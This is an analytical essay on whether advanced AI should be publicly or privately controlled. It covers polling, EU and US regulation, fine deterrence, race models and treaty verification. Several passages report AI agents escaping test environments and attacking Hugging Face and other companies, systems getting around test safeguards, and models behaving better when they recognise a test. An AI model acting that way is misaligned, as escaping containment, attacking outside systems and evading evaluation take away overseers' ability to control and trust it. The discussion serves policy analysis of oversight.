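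People are also wary of the companies. Only 27 percent of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025, according to Gallup (2026). In a poll of voters published shortly before the November elections, more than half opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). In Georgia, the state university interviewed 1,000 likely voters by telephone in October. Nearly seven in ten thought the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves, and 61 percent of Republicans agreed, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026).

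But Americans disagree about which part of government should oversee AI. In the Fox News poll, 26 percent chose state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president, while 28 percent chose the technology industry itself. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well. The respondents were talking about regulation, so their answers don't show support for public ownership. They were also all Americans, and a joint project would have to answer to voters in other countries too.

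### Would voters be more cautious than developers?

Judging by these figures, the average American would develop AI more slowly than the leading companies have. That weakens the second premise of the inherited-flaws argument. Uninformed people may misjudge AI, but they seem more likely to reject a safe model than to demand a dangerous one. For someone who mainly fears losing control of AI, rejecting a safe model is a much less serious mistake, though it could delay medical treatments that would save many lives.

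Many ordinary people also take the worst outcomes seriously. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33 percent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, and 65 percent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. However, somebody who tells a pollster they want a slower pace may still vote on prices or immigration, and may object when a pause costs money.

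Public caution may also fail to address the danger of advanced AI. The Georgia poll found 61 percent of voters against building more data centres, and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution lists their main concerns as the environment, the quality of life nearby and the use of water and electricity. Fewer data centres would slow the training of large models but would not make the models easier to control. Safety might even decline if a company moved its computers to a country with weaker rules.

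Some company leaders have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, the Los Angeles Times notes, while President Trump has resisted one for fear of helping China. The AP-NORC poll that found 64 percent of adults worried about the pace of AI also found that 31 percent approve of the president's approach to it. A government-run project would take its orders from him and his successors, who may be much less cautious than the public. Voters could object at the next election, but they would have to weigh AI against every other issue. An assembly with a binding vote on releases would give the public's caution more direct influence, if a government or company were willing to be bound by it.

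## Whether regulation can make developers act well

Unless the public owns the developer, it can impose caution only through rules, and some people doubt that rules are enough. They argue that a rule can require only what a regulator can describe in advance and check afterwards. The people who build a frontier model are the first to encounter its new hazards, often before anyone outside has thought of them. They also decide which odd results to investigate and how hard to look for an ability they hope isn't there. Regulators never see most of these choices, so safety depends on the developer having good motives, which a law cannot create.

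The argument is right that compliance is hard to check, but it overstates the difficulty of specifying what developers must do. A law can impose a general duty to find and reduce serious risks without naming each one, much as courts expect surgeons to take reasonable care without listing every possible mistake. Someone must still check whether the developer searched hard enough for those risks.

Rules can still reduce risk substantially. As an example with invented figures, suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and six of the ten percentage points come from hazards that a regulator can describe and check. Perfect enforcement would cut the risk to 4 percent, and any further reduction would depend on the developer's own conduct.

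Developers aren't always the first to learn of a hazard. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said in November that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Good motives help with such hazards only if they lead a company to monitor its systems more closely.

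### When AI moves faster than the rules

Bostrom thinks the problem would grow if AI advanced very quickly. Officials need time to draft and test a regulation, and many decisions would be too new or too technical to regulate anyway. He compares this to a military campaign, which commanders cannot run by issuing regulations. The faster events moved, the more would depend on "the values and competence of the specific individuals who occupy key positions". He means people in companies as well as governments, so this is not an argument for either public or private control. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials working inside the company, or a board that monitors it continuously.

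Europe's experience shows how slow regulation can be. The EU agreed its AI Act in 2024 but could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 6 November, almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, as Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports. It asked how many there had been, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

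Some rules can take effect quickly because officials write them beforehand. American stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when share prices fall by a set percentage. A law could likewise require a developer to stop a training run if a model escaped from its test environment, and leave people to decide later whether to resume. This works only for warning signs that someone has thought of and can detect.

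Rules can also influence who holds key positions. Since 2016, British banks have needed regulators' approval to appoint their most senior managers, each of whom is personally responsible for a specific part of the business. A similar rule for AI developers could keep out people with a record of hiding problems, but it could not identify who would act well under pressure they had never faced.

### What the new laws can check

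The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on models whose abilities could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the developers of these models to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The EU can inspect models as well as paperwork. *Article 92* of the act, as published by the European Commission, lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or have independent experts do it. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what they may request, including the model weights, the computers that run the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing. In principle, this comes close to the inside access that seemed to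 be the main advantage of a government-run project.

The EU's AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work, and it took months to get Anthropic's Mythos model for testing after US export control orders (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). The office also relies heavily on what developers say about themselves. In November, three research and advocacy groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify claims about test results and the computing power used (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

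Nobody has settled whether the act covers models still in testing. It excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Yet the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, as did the break-ins at other companies by models from Anthropic and Google that *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes. Some lawyers think the exemption puts such tests beyond the AI Office's reach, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Four members of the European Parliament, including one of the act's lead negotiators, say the same. The Commission rejects this, and its spokesman said the act applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, The New Indian Express reports. If the lawyers are right,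 the act doesn't apply when developers first encounter new hazards.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers less but clearly applies to developers' internal work. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state within 15 days and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar documents, allows 72 hours for incident reports and sets up an office to receive them. Illinois has enacted its own law, SB 315.

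| Law | What the authority can check | Largest fine | Can it keep a model off the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, incident reports and the model itself | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | Yes, within the EU |
| California SB 53 | Mainly what developers publish or report | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly what developers publish or report | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |

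None of these three laws requires a developer to get permission before training a model. A company could meet many of the American requirements by writing an honest but weak safety framework and following it.

### How much a fine deters

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, refuses access to a model, or supplies misleading information.

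Suppose a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion could gain by skipping a required safety test. The largest fine is 3 percent of turnover, or $1.2 billion. If the regulator has a 20 percent chance of catching the company, the expected fine is at most $240 million. A company that cares only about money will therefore skip the test whenever it expects to gain more than that. In general, a fine *F* with a probability *p* of detection deters such a company only from violations that would gain it less than *pF*.

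Deterring a gain of $1 billion would take a fine of $5 billion at the same rate of detection. To deter it with the maximum legal fine, the regulator would have to catch the company 83 percent of the time. Even the expected fine of $240 million may be an overestimate, because the fine must be proportionate and the maximum is based on the previous year's turnover. If sales have doubled since then, the maximum is 1.5 percent of current turnover. California's maximum of $1 million is about 13 minutes of this company's sales.

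The power to bar a model from the market adds much more deterrence. *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the procedural rules allow an urgent order that keeps a model off the market before a full investigation. Suppose the company makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, so that a six-month ban costs it $4 billion in sales, including $2 billion in profit. The total penalty then rises from $1.2 billion to $3.2 billion, which deters gains of up to $640 million at a 20 percent chance of detection. If whistleblowers or inspectors raised that chance to 60 percent, the figure would rise to $1.92 billion.

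A ban can also prevent harm, whereas a fine comes afterwards and can't be collected if the catastrophe has killed the people who would enforce it. But the EU's ban applies only within the EU. A company could stop selling the model there and keep selling it elsewhere, or use it internally to build the next one.

### Three cases in which rules failed

Fines can make behaviour worse. For *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six centres began charging parents 10 shekels (then a little under $3) for collecting a child at least ten minutes late. Late pick-ups rose over the next few weeks and settled at about twice their earlier level. They stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week. There was no such rise at the four centres that never charged a fine.

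After day-care centres in Haifa introduced a small fine for late pickup, more parents came late. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine made her time something they could buy. They also consider another explanation, that parents learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen to them. Either might apply to AI. A company could treat a fine of 3 percent of turnover as the price of moving quickly, and engineers who used to ask whether a model was safe might start asking whether it complied. But a larger fine might have worked in Haifa, and a company's shareholders may feel less guilt to begin with than the parents did.

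Volkswagen shows how a company can pass a test without serving its purpose. From 2009 it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

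An AI model might also behave better when it recognises a test, even if its developer didn't intend it to. Researchers from West Virginia University uncovered the high emissions by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI would be testing models in real use and without warning, which is a good reason for the EU to be able to switch off a developer's logs. Volkswagen was eventually punished, paying more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and other costs, but only after years of pollution.

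Boeing's 737 MAX shows the danger of letting a company check itself. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacked the staff to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification on its behalf. Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor, and made it more powerful during development without ensuring that the right FAA officials understood the change. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. A US House committee reported in 2020 that 39 percent of the certification employees who responded to an internal Boeing survey had perceived undue pressure.

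The Boeing case is a warning to an AI regulator with 125 staff, which will have to rely on developers' own tests. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, and the case doesn't show that the FAA could have managed without them. They needed protection from their managers and a way to report directly to the FAA.

### Reaching the choices that regulators don't see

Rules can do some good without changing anyone's motives. If there is no common minimum standard, investors might replace careful managers with ones who move faster. Regulation can therefore preserve good motives, even though it could not have created them, at least among companies under the same law.

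In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite recommend a way to regulate both good and bad companies. The regulator begins with persuasion and moves up a pyramid of penalties only if a company doesn't cooperate, from warnings to fines, prosecution and finally the loss of its licence. Companies that want to behave well get advice instead of threats, which avoids the day-care problem, and the others know that the penalties will escalate if they don't cooperate. They would also give public-interest groups access to the regulator's information, to make it harder for the industry to capture the regulator.

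The EU's powers roughly fit this pattern, since the AI Office can move from questions to talks, inspections, fines and finally a ban. The approach works if the regulator and the company deal with each other repeatedly and the first offence is survivable. It also needs a regulator willing to use its strongest penalty, and The New Indian Express reports doubts that the EU wants such a fight with the companies, most of which are American.

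The American nuclear industry found another way to influence everyday conduct. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years. These inspectors know what good work looks like and can notice sloppy habits that break no rule. Chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, and poor grades can raise a plant's insurance costs.

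The political scientist Joseph Rees credits the institute with much of the industry's improvement in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). His title refers to the companies' shared fear that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. But he thinks the institute needed the government regulator's backing. The institute's inspectors had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it in 1987, after learning that operators had slept on duty. Peer inspection would be harder in AI because AI companies compete and would hesitate to let a rival's engineers look around, whereas most nuclear companies had regional monopolies.

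Other proposals tackle particular parts of the problem:

- **Safety cases** make the developer argue that its model is acceptably safe, so that the regulator doesn't have to list every hazard. The regulator still needs enough expertise to find what the argument leaves out.
- **Embedded evaluators** work inside the company and can see its choices as it makes them. Hungary has proposed them to the other EU countries, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, and some companies have promised to admit them voluntarily. Evaluators who stay for years may come to think like their hosts, so they would need to rotate.
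- **Checks on chips** could reveal a hidden training run. In one proposal that Belfield describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to chips chosen at random. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work.
- **Liability** makes a company pay for harm even if no rule had mentioned the hazard. It deters less when the damage could exceed what the company is worth, unless the law also requires insurance. The EU has shelved rules that would have made it easier to hold AI developers liable.
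- **Whistleblower protection** reaches the people who know about the hidden choices. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and the AI Office has opened a channel for such reports, according to Mätzler.

Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators answer the original argument most directly, because they can tell a regulator about things it would never have thought to ask about. This still depends on someone's character, but one honest engineer among hundreds may be enough to alert the regulator. Without such a channel, the regulator has to rely on the honesty of the people in charge. If each of 20 engineers who knew of a danger had a 10 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88 percent. These figures are invented too, and colleagues who share a culture or fear the same manager do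 not act independently.

### The same gap in a state laboratory

Public ownership would not close the gap between what developers know and what their overseers can check. A government scientist, like a company scientist, decides whether to spend another week investigating an odd result, and a minister sees no more of that decision than a regulator would. A government can give its own laboratory orders without first writing a regulation, which helps when events move quickly, but it can't order staff to deal with a hazard that nobody has reported.

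In 2006, a Nimrod aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod, which should have identified the fire risk. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the work had been little more than paperwork, because the people involved assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A private contractor wrote the safety case, but the ministry, which owned the aircraft and employed the crew, accepted it.

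Some regulatory tools work less well on a state laboratory than on a company. A fine moves money from one public account to another, and no shareholder loses anything. According to the European Commission, the AI Act counts a public authority as a developer if it places a model on the market. But a laboratory that built a model only for secret government work might never do that, and the act exempts AI used solely for defence or national security. Governments have often kept their own dangerous facilities away from outside regulators. Staff might have to break secrecy laws to report a danger and could go to prison for it, while a company's employees would risk only their jobs.

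Rules cannot cover every decision a developer makes. If that is a reason to reject regulated private development, it is also a reason to doubt a government project, especially one ordered to build advanced AI before its rivals.

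## Whether public control would slow the race

A developer that fears being beaten has a reason to skimp on safety. Public control might ease that fear by merging the competing companies into one project, or by getting rival countries to accept the same limits. But a merger at home could alarm governments abroad, and limits help only if each side can check that the other is complying.

### A model of the race

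In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use a simple mathematical model to show how racing could lead to a disaster that nobody wants. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

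Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so a team gains little by cutting corners when μ is high.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by ε*se*/μ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which lowers its expected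 payoff by ε/*n*.

The gain equals the cost when *s* = μ/(*en*), and the teams choose that safety level, or complete safety if μ is at least *en*. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When μ is less than *en*, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and the risk is 50 percent, while five teams choose one fifth and the risk is 80 percent.

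The model's formulas give these risks when μ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. If everyone knows every team's capability, the strongest team wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the level of enmity between teams. Hastings-Woodhouse saw access to secret intelligence about foreign AI work as one advantage of a government project. In the model, such knowledge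 would raise the risk between two bitter rivals from 50 to 67 percent.

Adding teams can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, *e* is 0.5 and μ is 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the choice of μ is arbitrary and the model is very simple. Armstrong and colleagues note that real teams might dislike some rivals more than others, know only roughly how capable they are, and change their plans as the race goes on. The model also has no regulator and no small accidents that might warn everyone. In the model, any team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to fall behind, which may not be true of superintelligence.

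### Merging the American companies

If the US government merged four American companies that were racing one Chinese developer, the number of teams would fall from five to two. The risk would then fall from 80 to 50 percent, provided that enmity stayed at 1 and no team knew its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues consider mergers the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

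But enmity may not stay the same. An American company would probably mind losing to another American company less than the US government would mind losing to China's. When nobody knows any team's capability, the risk of disaster depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 face the same 50 percent risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. So replacing five companies whose enmity is below 0.4 with two state projects whose enmity is 1 would make a disaster more likely. This comparison is rough, since the model gives every pair of teams the same enmity.

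Armstrong and colleagues also list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. This is a reason to include China in a project and to worry about one meant to beat China.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. A single project would reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside it could still compete with one another, and if the companies stayed separate, regulation could also reduce racing between them. A merger would also remove any pressure to compete on safety, including the incentive to publish safety research.

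The comparison therefore depends on how well the government would regulate the companies if it left them separate. Forethought thinks it is fairly feasible to control the harmful effects of domestic racing. The laws in California and New York fall well short of doing so.

### Whether a larger lead would buy more caution

Forethought points out that pooling American companies' chips could reduce racing with China, because a larger lead leaves time to slow down later. MacAskill gives the same reason for favouring a joint project. The race model supports this, because the leader's safety level rises with its lead. With an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 70 percent at a lead of 0.3 and 20 percent at a lead of 0.8.

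The lead might not grow, however. China could merge its own developers in response, and might do so faster and more efficiently. Bureaucracy or the loss of competing ideas might slow the American project. China might also try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made.

A project also would not necessarily use its lead for safety, although the leading team in the model does. Forethought warns that a government that had merged its companies to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even if it had more time to do so. Donald Trump showed this attitude in September 2026, when he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He treated the lead as something to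 protect, citing it as a reason not to open up American AI to China. Schneier and Sanders put Chinese developers only a few months behind, so the US may also have less time than he thinks.

### Whether one project could keep its secrets

A merged project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, and it could use the government's best defences. Forethought agrees that this would make theft harder, all else being equal. But foreign governments would have more to gain from stealing the only leading model, and might start trying earlier. Some weak points, such as staff and buildings, increase with a project's size, so a very large project could have more of them than several small companies.

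Theft matters to the race because it can wipe out a lead. Suppose several separate companies are 12 months ahead of China and have a 50 percent chance of losing their best model to Chinese spies. Their expected lead is 6 months. If a merged project were 15 months ahead and cut the chance of theft to 40 percent, its expected lead would be 9 months. If more determined attacks raised the chance to 70 percent, the expected lead would be only 4.5 months. **These figures are invented.**

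Forethought expects a merger to be better at stopping ordinary thieves than at stopping China, which has the skill to succeed and would have more reason to try. A merger might therefore reduce misuse by criminals without doing much to protect the American lead. If the government required strong security, separate companies might also pay for it to stay in a very profitable business.

Forethought tentatively concludes that merging western AGI projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It also expects a merger to intensify racing between the United States and China. Forethought calls the overall question "very unclear" and describes its note as rough research. Its firmest advice is that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

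### "The Manhattan Trap"

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the stronger claim that a race between states to build superintelligence is self-defeating. They take two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They ask what would follow if both assumptions were true, without defending either.

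The first consequence is a danger of war. If superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, China or Russia would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. China might hold back if it didn't realise what was coming, but then it wouldn't be racing either. The United States could try to hide the project, but its data centres and electricity use would probably reveal it. China might also wait because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

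Better security would not solve this problem. China could keep up if spies could steal the project's work, and it would have more reason to attack if they couldn't.

If the assumptions are correct, loss of control is also more likely. Other states could catch up or interfere if AI improved gradually, so a decisive advantage would probably require very rapid progress, perhaps from AI systems improving themselves. That would leave little time to learn how to control them. Losing control of a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be exceptionally dangerous. Even if the system obeyed its operators, they might use it to take over their own country.

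Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back as long as it believed the other would too. In their example, both states get 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but only this version fits their explanation.)

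If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* to it and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The state should hold back if *p* is greater than one ninth, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman therefore think even imperfect inspections could support an agreement.

The threshold depends heavily on what a state thinks it would gain by winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, the state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing the same. If it were worth 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections alone could not make restraint worthwhile.

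Another of their examples shows how much trust a state might want. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90 percent sure that it can control it. It sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, and considers that outcome as bad as losing control. It builds, because the risk is 10 percent if it does and 20 percent if it waits. It would wait only if it were more than 90 percent sure of China's restraint. If the dangers of war and tyranny raised the risk of building to 40 percent, it would need to be only more than 60 percent sure.

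The argument is convincing if leaders accept all its premises, but they may not. A president who thinks that losing control is unlikely will see much more to gain from winning. Governments might also race for economic benefits or smaller military gains without expecting a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that other states could probably keep up if AI's abilities grew and spread gradually. States would then have less reason to launch a surprise attack, but competition could still lead developers to cut corners on safety.

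The argument doesn't favour private companies either. If China feared American superintelligence, it would have much the same reason to attack a company's data centre as a government's, especially if the government could take over the company. A declared national project might provoke China sooner, but if a private project could also provoke it, the way to avoid that danger is to limit both public and private projects.

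### What a treaty would have to count

Countries can agree on limits without sharing a project. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on the computation that developers may use to train AI and to run it. An agreement that limited only training would leave out a risk, because a finished model can become more dangerous if its owner runs it faster.

Belfield describes two institutions that could check compliance with such limits, although he aims to make frontier AI safer, not to stop it. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set safety standards, inspect projects and help spread the benefits of AI. A second agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar members from selling large numbers of the most advanced AI chips to countries that failed the agency's checks. Chips go out of date too quickly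 for countries to rely on a stockpile, so they would have a continuing reason to comply.

| What inspectors count | How they could check | How a state might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A registry of serial numbers, with random audits | Smuggle chips, or make its own outside the registry |
| Data centres | Satellites, electricity records and visits | Spread the chips over many small sites |
| Training runs | Usage reports and coded challenges to the chips | Split up a run, or find methods that need less computation |
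| Running finished models | Records of total computation | Disguise the work as something permitted |

AI chips are relatively easy to track. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that they make up about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Belfield thinks a registry could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each chip would have its own number, and each owner would be responsible for it until the next owner took over. The companies that control the key steps in making these chips are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

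Inspectors could check a random sample of registered chips instead of every one. If 1 percent had gone missing, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95). A smuggler supplying a data centre for frontier training would have to divert a large number of chips. But these checks wouldn't detect chips that had never been in the registry.

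Inspectors could also narrow down where a chip is by sending a coded message that only that chip could answer and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answered within 10 milliseconds could be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Belfield adds that manufacturers could limit how fast chips exchange data, so that nobody could link them into a cluster for frontier training. Chips could also require continuing coded approval, as Bostrom suggests for data centres.

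Ownership records would not be enough, however, because a developer can rent chips in another country. In November 2026 the United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. Experts said this closed a loophole that had given China access to billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best chips, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). A treaty would therefore have to track who uses chips as well as who owns them.

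Inspections must also reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it becomes vulnerable. Katzke and Futerman cite research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping large training centres apart from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit one without seeing the other.

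Katzke and Futerman expect work on superintelligence to be fairly easy to distinguish from civilian AI, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on it. The distinction is less clear when companies develop their strongest models in stages and sell each one to the public. Inspectors might see a huge training run without knowing whether it would produce a better office assistant or a military danger. A cap on computation would mean inspectors didn't have to make that judgment, but it would also block harmless models above the cap. Katzke and Futerman admit that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less computation.

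The agency might also take too long to build. The IAEA was set up in 1957, but its members didn't agree on a model for inspections until the early 1970s. Belfield would start with joint testing by national AI safety institutes, followed by common standards, remote monitoring and finally visits to data centres. He thinks the process could take years or decades. If AGI arrives sooner, inspectors may have no authority when governments most need them.

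### Who could punish a great power

A ban on chip sales would work best against countries that have to import chips. It would put much less pressure on the United States, which is home to the largest buyers and many of the designers. The Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines and Taiwan could refuse to manufacture chips, but both depend on American companies and military protection. China is already under American export controls and has been trying to make its own chips.

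Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin without China, partly because China objects to the chip controls and partly because of the fear of spying, which also keeps China out of his joint project. But an agency of American allies could slow only the race among its own members, and it might hold them back while China carried on. Belfield hopes that countries outside the agreement would accept inspections so that they could buy advanced chips again.

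Katzke and Futerman rely less on punishment. They think rational states would have no reason to break an agreement unless they believed others were breaking it, so the fear of restarting the race might be enough to make them comply. Others want harsher enforcement. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, wrote in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre in an air strike. Such a threat might deter a small country, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start the war the treaty was meant to prevent.

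This leaves great powers free to withdraw, which Finke's proposed treaty would allow with four months' notice. Inspections would at least warn the others. A government that learned of a secret project early could resume its own work or threaten sanctions, and that prospect might discourage cheating. Without inspections, each side might race because it suspected the other of doing so.

### What diplomacy had produced by late 2026

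Governments have discussed limits on AI more than they have agreed on them. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and senior staff at AI companies, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). That November, Xi Jinping promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which Chinese officials said could be based in Shanghai. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported that the United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies.

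In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the Finnish president's website, after incidents in which AI systems had got around the safeguards on their tests. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deploying a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge its risks. According to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), they also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help with verification and call states together when AI crosses certain levels of ability.

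Twenty-two leaders endorsed the statement, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The statement isn't binding and doesn't specify which abilities would trigger a meeting. It also includes no call for a slowdown or pause, as the Greek news site Enikos noted. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said he would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep the question open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved.

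In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), the head of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' calls but said that they needed practical measures. He wants every country to license developers, hold them liable for harm and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. He also wants a halt to the most dangerous work, especially on AI systems that improve themselves. In the same week, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

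Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. They also scheduled talks on AI for November, according to CBS News. Such a channel could prevent a war if, for example, an American AI agent attacked a Chinese network by accident and each government had to decide quickly whether the other had ordered it. The channel would not limit how large a model either country could train.

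The two presidents met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, three days after the US Commerce Department issued its new rules on remote access to chips, which China opposed. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi told Trump their countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. At the summit, Trump promised to resist "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, WFTV reports.

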